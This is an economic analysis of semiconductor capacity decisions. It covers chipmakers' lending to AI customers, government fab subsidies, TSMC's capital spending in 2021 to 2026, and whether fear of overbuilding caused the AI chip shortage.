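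Suppose half of the illustrative fab's output goes to one AI company. The chipmaker lends that company the $6 billion it needs to pay for a year's wafers. That year the fab is full and the chipmaker reports a $4 billion profit. Then the AI company fails and repays nothing. The chipmaker writes off the $6 billion, and the fab runs half full for the next four years at a loss of $0.8 billion a year. Over the five years, the chipmaker loses $5.2 billion.

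If the chipmaker had refused the loan and left half the fab idle from the start, it would have lost $4 billion, so the loan added only $1.2 billion to its loss, the variable cost of the extra wafers. Lending to customers is therefore tempting for a company that has already built its fabs, especially a memory maker whose chips sell for several times what they cost to make.

The chipmaker faces a bigger danger if it builds more capacity because of orders it has financed. If it builds another $10 billion of capacity for this customer and the customer fails, it can lose both the loan and most of that $10 billion. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, had promised about $8 billion of financing by 2000 to its customers, many of them young telephone and internet companies. When several went bankrupt from 2001, Lucent lost both loans and future orders.

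Nvidia already does much more of this than the memory makers. According to *엔비디아 AI 금융지원 재점검···K반도체 충격파 대비해야* (신, 2026), it has been working with Apollo, BlackRock and other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centres. By late November it was checking the risks more strictly, and new investments and guarantees might have to meet tougher standards. That could make it harder for smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips to buy Nvidia's processors, which need Korean memory. The money might go to the largest cloud companies instead.

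For Samsung and SK Hynix, stricter checks could mean fewer but more reliable orders in 2027. Both companies are exposed to Nvidia's lending decisions even if they lend nothing themselves, and they probably know little about the terms. Apollo's involvement shows that the same investment firms can hold stakes in both fabs and data centres. In an AI slump, these firms would lose money on both, just when chipmakers might need new money from them.

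### What governments pay, and what they get

Governments have supported new fabs with grants, tax credits and shares.

- The United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories in its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Its largest awards were up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung, which it pays as each project reaches agreed milestones. It also gives chipmakers a tax credit, originally 25% of the cost of qualifying plants and raised to 35% from 2026.
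- Japan offered up to ¥476 billion for TSMC's first fab at Kumamoto and ¥732 billion for the second. In return, the company has to keep producing for at least ten years. Japan had also promised more than ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 to Rapidus, a new company that plans to make 2-nanometre chips and started with only ¥7.3 billion from private shareholders.
- Germany is paying up to €5 billion towards a fab in Dresden that will cost more than €10 billion. TSMC owns 70% of it, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. In a supply crisis, the fab has to give priority to European orders.
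- South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' factories from 15% to 20% in 2025.

If one of these fabs stands empty, the government loses what it has paid, but in most cases the owners lose more. Korean chipmakers bear 80% of the cost even if they can use the whole tax credit. In Dresden, the government and the owners would each bear about half the loss. But if Rapidus failed to win customers, Japanese taxpayers would bear most of the loss.

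The US government took on a different risk in August 2025, when it agreed to invest $8.9 billion in Intel for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about 10% of the company. The money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received, including part of its CHIPS award. Unlike a grant, the shares let the government profit directly if Intel succeeds, but its claim ranks behind those of Intel's lenders if the company fails. The government agreed not to take a board seat, and it can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business. This option gives Intel a reason to keep that business, even if selling it would reduce the risk to other shareholders.

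### Do subsidies cause overbuilding?

A subsidy gives a chipmaker a reason to build more. If the owner of the illustrative fab gets a tax credit for 35% of the fab's full cost, or $7 billion, depreciation falls from $4 billion a year to $2.6 billion, and the book break-even falls from 58% of capacity to 44%. In the earlier newsvendor example, the best capacity rises from 937,000 wafers to about 1.05 million. In the bad case, the fab still loses $13 billion over five years, but the public bears $7 billion of that.

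Subsidies can also hide an overbuild. Suppose three governments each pay 35% of the cost of one such fab, and the world needs only 900,000 more wafers a year. Each fab runs half full, sells its wafers for $20,000 each and makes a profit of $0.6 billion a year. Without the subsidies, each would lose $0.8 billion a year. Two fabs running at 75% of capacity could have made the same number of wafers, and each would have made a profit of $1.6 billion a year without subsidies.

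Supporters of subsidies reply that private companies ignore much of the harm a shortage does to everyone else. A chipmaker counts its own lost sales, but not the wages workers lose when their factory stops for lack of a chip, or the danger to a country whose supply a war could cut off. On the numbers above, the extra capacity is worth its cost if each missing wafer does at least $5,300 of harm that the chipmaker ignores.

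For some chips the harm could easily be greater than that, as it was in the car chip shortage of 2021. But the shortage offers only limited support for public funding, because the carmakers bore much of the loss themselves and could have reduced it by signing contracts or keeping larger stocks. Many of the missing chips also came from older processes, so another leading-edge fab would have helped little. The case for public money is stronger for the risk of a war or blockade around Taiwan, because few private buyers would pay enough to insure against it.

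Spare capacity also has to be usable in an emergency. A half-empty memory fab can supply most computer makers quickly, but a half-empty foundry can't easily replace TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, because customers have designed their chips for TSMC's process. A government would get more protection from a blockade with a fab that already makes its customers' designs, even if the government paid those customers to split their orders.

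TSMC's CHIPS award is only about 2.5% of the planned cost of its Arizona campus, too little to cause much overbuilding by itself, though the tax credit is worth far more. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion for its planned fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them when it couldn't see enough demand.

An empty shell is much cheaper insurance than an idle, fully equipped fab. It would help in a long shortage, but in a sudden blockade the government would have to find the tools when every other country wanted them too.

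## Does fear of overbuilding limit the growth of AI hardware?

Chipmakers hesitate to build fabs because an idle one can cost them billions of dollars. Some analysts blame this hesitation for the shortage of AI chips. Their argument has four premises.

1. The supply of chips limits how fast AI companies can add computing power.
2. Today's supply depends on what chipmakers decided to spend years ago.
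3. Fear of unused capacity held that spending down.
4. Chipmakers would have spent more if demand had looked firmer.

All four premises have to be true of the same years and the same part of the supply chain. If AI companies were short of power in 2024, for example, another wafer fab would not have helped them much that year.

### Chips, packaging and power

The first premise holds for 2026. CNAS describes AI companies cutting back for lack of computing power. Anthropic tightened customers' peak-hour usage limits for its Claude models, and Meta planned to run some older data centres for longer because it couldn't get enough new servers.

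The premise that a shortage of chips limits AI's growth is weaker for earlier years. In *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery article, the analyst Ben Thompson quotes executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta who said demand for AI exceeded their capacity, which he attributes to a shortage of chips. But CNAS found that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025.

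Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than wafers, were the main bottlenecks in the 2025 chip shortage. It worked out how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon each sold or held in stock, then converted those figures into wafers, packaging and memory. It estimated that the four companies used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers.

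The HBM figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because Epoch AI measured supply by the value of the HBM sold. AI chips are almost the only use for HBM, so the four companies' share would be high even in a glut. The packaging figure is more convincing because it compares use with capacity. The low share of wafers suggests that AI companies could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

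Fear of overbuilding does not easily explain the packaging shortage. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000. TSMC may have started expanding too late, but it didn't hold back much after that. The explanation fits HBM better, because memory makers had cut investment after the 2023 slump.

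### Old budgets and new wafers

The second premise follows from how long a fab takes to build. TSMC expected its 2026 budget to add almost nothing to that year's output, so it made most of the wafers it sold in 2026 with capacity it had paid for by 2024. The table shows its capital spending, with the 2026 changes calculated from the midpoint of the budget range.

| Year | TSMC's capex | Change on the year before | Share of sales |
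|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30.0bn | +74% | 53% |
| 2022 | $36.3bn | +21% | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4bn | −16% | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8bn | −2% | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9bn | +37% | 33% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64bn | +52% | 35% |

TSMC's 2026 budget is a record, but it is a much smaller share of sales than the 2021 budget was. Higher prices explain part of the drop, since a company that charges more per wafer needs fewer tools for the same sales.

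TSMC's spending cuts in 2023 and 2024 were small relative to its total capacity but large relative to the capacity AI used. If the company had kept spending at its 2022 rate, it would have invested another $12.4 billion over the two years. About three quarters of that would have gone to advanced processes at its current split of spending. At the cost of the illustrative fab ($20 billion for 600,000 wafers a year), that share would have paid for capacity of about 280,000 wafers a year. Epoch AI puts the world's supply of advanced wafers for 2025 at 3.2 million to 3.5 million. The extra capacity would have added about 8% to that supply, but it equals roughly 70% of the number of wafers the four AI chip designers used.

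The estimate is rough, and AI companies would also have needed packaging and memory to use the extra wafers. TSMC can also raise output without new fabs, as it did by converting 5-nanometre tools. Still, a modest increase in a past budget could have made a large difference to AI companies in 2026 if TSMC had spent the money on the right node.

### What held spending down in 2023 and 2024

CNAS says that chipmakers' caution "directly contributed" to the shortage, noting that TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Thompson interprets TSMC's figures the same way. The cloud companies' spending rose sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but he thinks TSMC didn't believe the hype.

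The best-known evidence of fear is the admission by TSMC's C.C. Wei that he was "very nervous" about AI demand. But he said this in January 2026, while announcing a budget about a third larger than the previous year's. The remark doesn't show what TSMC's managers were thinking in 2023.

TSMC had started cutting capital spending before the AI boom. In October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's release, it reduced that year's planned spending from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion. It attributed about half of the cut to a weaker outlook for the next few years and half to late deliveries of tools. In 2023 its sales fell by 9% in dollars. A company with falling sales and no reason to expect an AI boom would have spent less even without a fear of overbuilding.

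The 2024 budget is harder to explain this way, because TSMC's sales rose by 30% that year and the cloud companies were clearly spending heavily on AI. But the main chip shortage was in packaging, and about 30% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was still idle in early 2025, so building more wafer fabs would have looked wasteful.

Some customers did ask for much more. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI recalls in an essay on lead times that chip manufacturers and investors reacted with disbelief. A chipmaker that thinks a forecast is far too high expects less demand. Fear of overbuilding is different, because a chipmaker can accept a forecast as likely and still worry that demand will fall short.

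In the newsvendor example, a low forecast can matter more than uncertainty. At $20,000 a wafer, doubling the uncertainty reduced the best capacity by only 7%, from 937,000 wafers to 874,000. But capex pays for additions to capacity, so even a little extra caution could cause a large fall in spending. If the chipmaker already had capacity for 850,000 wafers, doubling the uncertainty would cut the amount it wanted to add from 87,000 to 24,000, a fall of 72%.

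For the memory makers, the third premise is probably right. They had just lost billions of dollars in a glut, and several cut investment sharply, though the losses also left them with less money to spend. For TSMC, a forecast that was too low seems a better explanation for 2023, while caution may have played a larger part in 2024. TSMC hasn't published the forecasts needed to confirm this.

### Would firmer demand have helped?

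TSMC's behaviour in 2026 is the best test of the fourth premise. As orders grew and Wei's checks on customers reassured him, the company raised its budget from between $52 billion and $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Asked why, Wei first named rising demand and pressure from customers, then higher tool prices, according to TSMC's transcript of the July call. Higher tool prices raise spending without adding capacity. If prices had risen by 5%, for example, about a third of the $8 billion increase would have added no capacity.

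TSMC also expects to spend far more in 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. 张 reports that forecasts of its 2027 capital spending averaged $75 billion in October, and that UBS expected $90 billion. By then customers had given TSMC a good deal of certainty about demand by booking its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and by taking all the planned output of the fourth Arizona fab before construction began, according to CNAS.

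But stronger demand doesn't always lead to more spending. In October TSMC raised its sales forecast but left its budget unchanged. With less than three months of the year left, it had little time to spend more. It also said tools were scarce, although it had told analysts in July that it expected no bottlenecks to its expansion. ASML sold 113 new lithography machines in the third quarter, up from 86 in the second, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026), but ASML still didn't expect to meet all the demand in 2027 or 2028.

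If ASML can't deliver more machines before 2028, TSMC can't equip many more fabs before then, however confident it is of demand. But tools may be scarce in 2026 partly because of toolmakers' own fear of overbuilding, since ASML and its suppliers also have to pay for capacity before they know whether chipmakers will use it.

A shortage of skilled labour could also limit growth. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) estimates that such a shortage makes it unlikely that chipmakers could supply more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative computing by 2034. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching that total would take more than 30 trillion of them running for a year. The estimate therefore rules out only some extreme scenarios, and the paper describes a large expansion as plausible.

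The shortage of people may matter more to particular projects, as it did when TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab. In January the analyst Brett Simpson asked Wei whether a lack of engineers was holding back expansion, and Wei answered by discussing construction times and productivity.

A power shortage can also reduce the later supply of chips. When AI companies order fewer chips because they expect to run short of power, chipmakers have less reason to expand, as CNAS notes, and there may be too few chips once power is available. So a power shortage in 2024 could have helped cause a chip shortage in 2026, even though chipmakers had judged their orders correctly.

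The fourth premise is therefore more convincing for TSMC's decisions in 2023 and 2024 than for those in late 2026. Binding orders in the earlier years might well have led it to build more, but by October 2026, more certainty about demand could do little to increase supply before 2028.

### Thompson's case for competition

Thompson argues in Stratechery that TSMC's caution about adding capacity is rational, because almost all of a foundry's costs are capital spending that it can't cut when demand disappoints. His complaint is that this caution moves the risk to customers. If TSMC builds too little, the cloud companies lose revenue they could have earned. They can't fix this by asking for more wafers, because TSMC has already declined to take the risk of overbuilding. He thinks only competition will make TSMC invest more.

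The newsvendor example shows that building cautiously can cost customers much more than it saves the chipmaker. Suppose again that a wafer sells for $20,000 and is worth $60,000 to the customers who need it. The chipmaker expects a profit of $4.8 billion a year at a capacity of 937,000 wafers and $4.4 billion at 1.13 million. At the larger capacity, customers would get 88,000 more wafers in an average year and gain $3.5 billion, almost nine times the $0.4 billion in expected profit that the chipmaker would lose.

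Another remedy is for the customers to pay the chipmaker $0.4 billion a year to build the extra capacity. With these numbers, their gain would still far exceed the payment. Take-or-pay contracts work similarly, and memory makers signed many of them in 2026 without a new competitor entering the market. Thompson's claim that only competition can help is therefore too strong.

Thompson may still be right that competition would help. A foundry with a serious rival loses more when it turns a customer away, because the customer may not come back. In the newsvendor example, a penalty of about $2,700 per missing wafer raised the best capacity from 937,000 wafers to 1 million. But competition can also lower prices. If the rival pushed the price down to $18,000, the chipmaker's best capacity would be about 955,000 wafers, hardly more than the original 937,000. The rival's own fabs would also add capacity,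 as Thompson says, though they would compete for some of the same customers.

When an analyst asked in July whether competition affected TSMC's capacity plans, Wei said that it always did. The threat was growing, as Intel had raised its 2026 capex from $18 billion to $20 billion and planned to spend significantly more in 2027 (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*). TSMC's orders were also growing, so we can't tell from its larger budget whether competition or orders had more effect.

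Thompson acknowledges that helping to build a stronger rival to TSMC is risky for the first customer. Getting a chip working on a new process takes years, and the first customer bears the risk that the process will be late or poor. Other customers benefit from the competition without taking that risk, so each customer has a reason to let someone else go first.

### Holding back to protect prices

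Chipmakers may also keep capacity low because a company with few rivals can earn more when its product is scarce, even if it knows exactly how much customers want. From outside, this looks much like fear of overbuilding, since in both cases the company turns down orders and reports large profits.

Deliberately restricting supply to raise prices is a poor explanation of TSMC's behavior. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so it has the power to restrict supply, and it has benefited from the shortage, with its gross margin rising from 56% in 2024 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. But a company that keeps a product scarce to raise its price should charge as much as customers will pay. TSMC charges much less than that if customers really want 30% to 50% more advanced wafers than it can make.

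TSMC's attitude to packaging suggests the same thing. When analysts asked in July about a competing technology from Intel, Wei said he welcomed it, because more packaging would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers. But competition is easier to welcome in a smaller part of the business, and he was less relaxed about it in wafers. TSMC may prefer to be rewarded with loyal customers and full fabs, which would still give it a reason not to build much spare capacity.

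Protecting prices is a more plausible motive for the large memory makers, since each can profit from holding back without any agreement. In a class action that began in 2018, some buyers claimed that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had conspired to restrict the supply of DRAM in 2016 and 2017 to raise its price. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. The judges found that the companies' similar behaviour was consistent with each pursuing its own interests.

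The dismissal means only that the buyers failed to make a plausible case for a conspiracy. Restraint could still have affected prices, because memory makers that watch one another and hold back independently can produce a shortage that looks the same to a buyer as one they had agreed on.

The two motives should lead to different responses to binding contracts. A memory maker that fears weak demand should build more once customers have promised to buy, but one that is protecting its prices has less reason to, unless the contracts also fix the price. Micron's capital spending rose along with its contracts, which fits the first motive. But most of the contracts include a price floor, so the rise could fit the second motive too, and memory was so profitable in 2026 that Micron might have built more fabs without the contracts. The evidence fits a mixture of the two motives.

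### When AI runs out of wafers to take

Until about 2025, AI companies could get more wafers and memory by outbidding other industries, so the supply of AI chips grew much faster than the number of fabs. That can't continue once AI uses most of the wafers.

Suppose AI uses 20% of leading-edge wafers and doubles its wafer use every year, while capacity grows by 8% a year. AI's share would reach 37% after one year and 69% after two. In the third year, AI would need 127% of all wafers. These illustrative figures leave out improvements in the chips. If each wafer provides 40% more computing power every year, AI companies can double their computing power with only 43% more wafers each year. The table shows the effects of these improvements and of faster capacity growth.

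| What doubles each year | Growth in capacity | AI's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Year in which AI needs more than 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's wafers | 8% | 37% | 69% | 127% | 3rd |
| AI's wafers | 25% | 32% | 51% | 82% | 4th |
| AI's computing power | 8% | 26% | 35% | 46% | 6th |
| AI's computing power | 25% | 23% | 26% | 30% | 13th |

A growth rate of 8% is close to the historical rate for TSMC's total capacity. 박 reports that the company told analysts in October that this rate had been in the middle to high single digits. Leading-edge capacity grows faster. On the July call, the analyst Evelyn Yu said a TSMC chart showed growth of about 25% a year for the 3- and 5-nanometre nodes together from 2022 to 2027, and about 70% a year for 2 nanometres from 2026 to 2028. Wei said the figures were now higher. The 2-nanometre growth starts from a small base, so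 25% is probably a better guide to the leading edge as a whole.

Assuming that computing power doubles each year may understate growth, though. CNAS says production of AI computing power has been growing more than threefold a year. With 40% more computing per wafer, tripling output takes slightly more than twice as many wafers each year, so the first two rows are closer to recent experience. Wei said in January that each recent generation of Nvidia chips had almost doubled or tripled performance. But newer processors use more silicon, so the gain per wafer is smaller than the gain per chip.

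Once AI has taken every wafer it can from other industries, its growth depends on new capacity and better chips. If the supply of wafers rose by 25% a year and the computing power from each wafer by 40%, AI's total computing power would grow by 75% a year instead of tripling. Other industries would resist well before AI took every wafer. Phone makers won't give up all of theirs, and neither will the companies that make ordinary server processors, which AI data centres also need.

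Signs of this appeared in 2026. Phones fell from 29% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026. Analysts cited by CNAS expected the PC market to shrink by 11% that year and the phone market by 13%, mostly because memory was expensive.

As AI takes a larger share of foundries' wafers, chipmakers' willingness to build matters more to AI each year, but chipmakers also have more reason to be cautious. If AI orders halve, a foundry that uses 20% of its wafers for AI is left with a tenth of its capacity idle, while one that uses 69% is left with more than a third idle. By 2028 this risk might be too large to ignore, even for a foundry that was right to ignore it in 2024.

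### How models represent slow expansion

Economists who forecast the growth of AI have to decide how quickly money can turn into chips. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, links investment in AI to the automation of work and to economic growth. Epoch AI's essay on lead times reports that, under GATE, the best amount to invest in AI today would be $25 trillion, but the essay calls this result dubious. It also notes that GATE doesn't model in much detail the steps that have to happen one after another.

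A model of this kind can represent slow expansion with an adjustment cost, an extra expense that grows with the speed of expansion. Suppose each fab costs $20 billion if the industry builds five in a year but $30 billion if it builds ten. A buyer with enough money can still have all ten. But if a fab takes three years to build, no amount of money spent in 2026 will open it in 2027. A model that includes the adjustment cost but not this delay will overestimate how fast AI hardware grows in the first few years, especially if the buyers are rich.

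Epoch AI's essay estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of an AI company's computing adds about a year between planning and use. A company can rent $30 million of computing almost at once, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Computing worth $300 billion may depend on new fabs, which take four to five years.

Investors want to see results at each scale before they pay for the next. OpenAI's computing was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035. Epoch AI was unsure how large the effect would be, and thought the delay for each tenfold increase might be less than half as long as it had assumed.

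At a growth rate of 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about three years anyway. An investor who waits for the results of one step before starting the next therefore loses time only if the lead time is longer than three years. By Epoch AI's estimates, lead times become that long at about the point where the next step needs new fabs. Waiting would cause much less delay if the next step needed only new data centres.

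The investors in this analysis fund AI companies, but chipmakers also delay investments they can't reverse, as any firm may. If an AI company waits a year to see how its products sell before ordering more chips, and the chipmaker then waits for the order before starting a fab, the two delays add up. GATE and the lead-time essay both leave out the chipmaker's delay, so they may still overestimate how quickly supply follows demand. But TSMC starts many fabs before it has firm orders, which shortens the total delay.

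### Whether more fabs would have been better

A limit on AI hardware is harmful only if the missing hardware would have been worth its cost. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), suggests that much of it might not be. The paper models AI companies that compete for a few dominant positions. Each invests partly to take business from the others, which benefits the winner much more than society. In the model, the companies invest about 50% more than the socially efficient amount under conservative assumptions, and about three times the efficient amount if demand responds less to price.

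The companies in the model also borrow and hold stakes in one another, so worse-than-expected results at one can hurt the others. Their hardware is specialised, so firms that have to sell it in a slump get low prices, and the bust is deeper after a larger boom.

A cautious chipmaker may benefit everyone if AI companies want too much hardware, but a chip shortage doesn't necessarily prevent overinvestment. The BIS estimate is based on what AI companies invested when they were already short of chips, so if the model is right, they overinvested despite the shortage. The shortage may even have increased their spending. If scarcity doubles the price of a chip and companies buy 30% fewer, they spend 40% more for less computing. Some of the apparent overinvestment may then be extra profit for chipmakers and memory makers.

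The model is hard to apply to fabs. TSMC already dominates its market and sells to most of the competing AI companies, so it has little reason to join such a race. The memory makers' contest for HBM orders fits the model better, though each of them can expect to keep some of the market. The paper is more useful to chipmakers as a warning about their customers. If AI companies failed and sold their processors cheaply, the buyers would need fewer new ones, and fabs built for the boom would lose orders.

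It also weakens Thompson's argument about lost revenue. He suggests that a chip shortage could cost the cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars. But some of that revenue would have come at the expense of other AI companies, so the loss to the economy as a whole is smaller than the companies' combined losses.

Neither Thompson nor the BIS paper includes the costs to other people. Buyers of phones and PCs pay more for memory, and CNAS warns that academic researchers may no longer be able to afford the computing they need. People who want AI development to slow down would count the shortage as a benefit.

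A surplus fab also costs society less than it costs its owner. If a glut cuts the price of a wafer from $20,000 to $14,000, the owner of an illustrative fab running at full capacity takes in $3.6 billion less a year, but its customers save the same amount. A leading-edge fab can also make phone and server processors, while a data centre full of AI processors has fewer other uses. Chipmakers have good reason to fear the loss, but they ignore their customers' gain, so they may build too little even when AI companies are buying too much.
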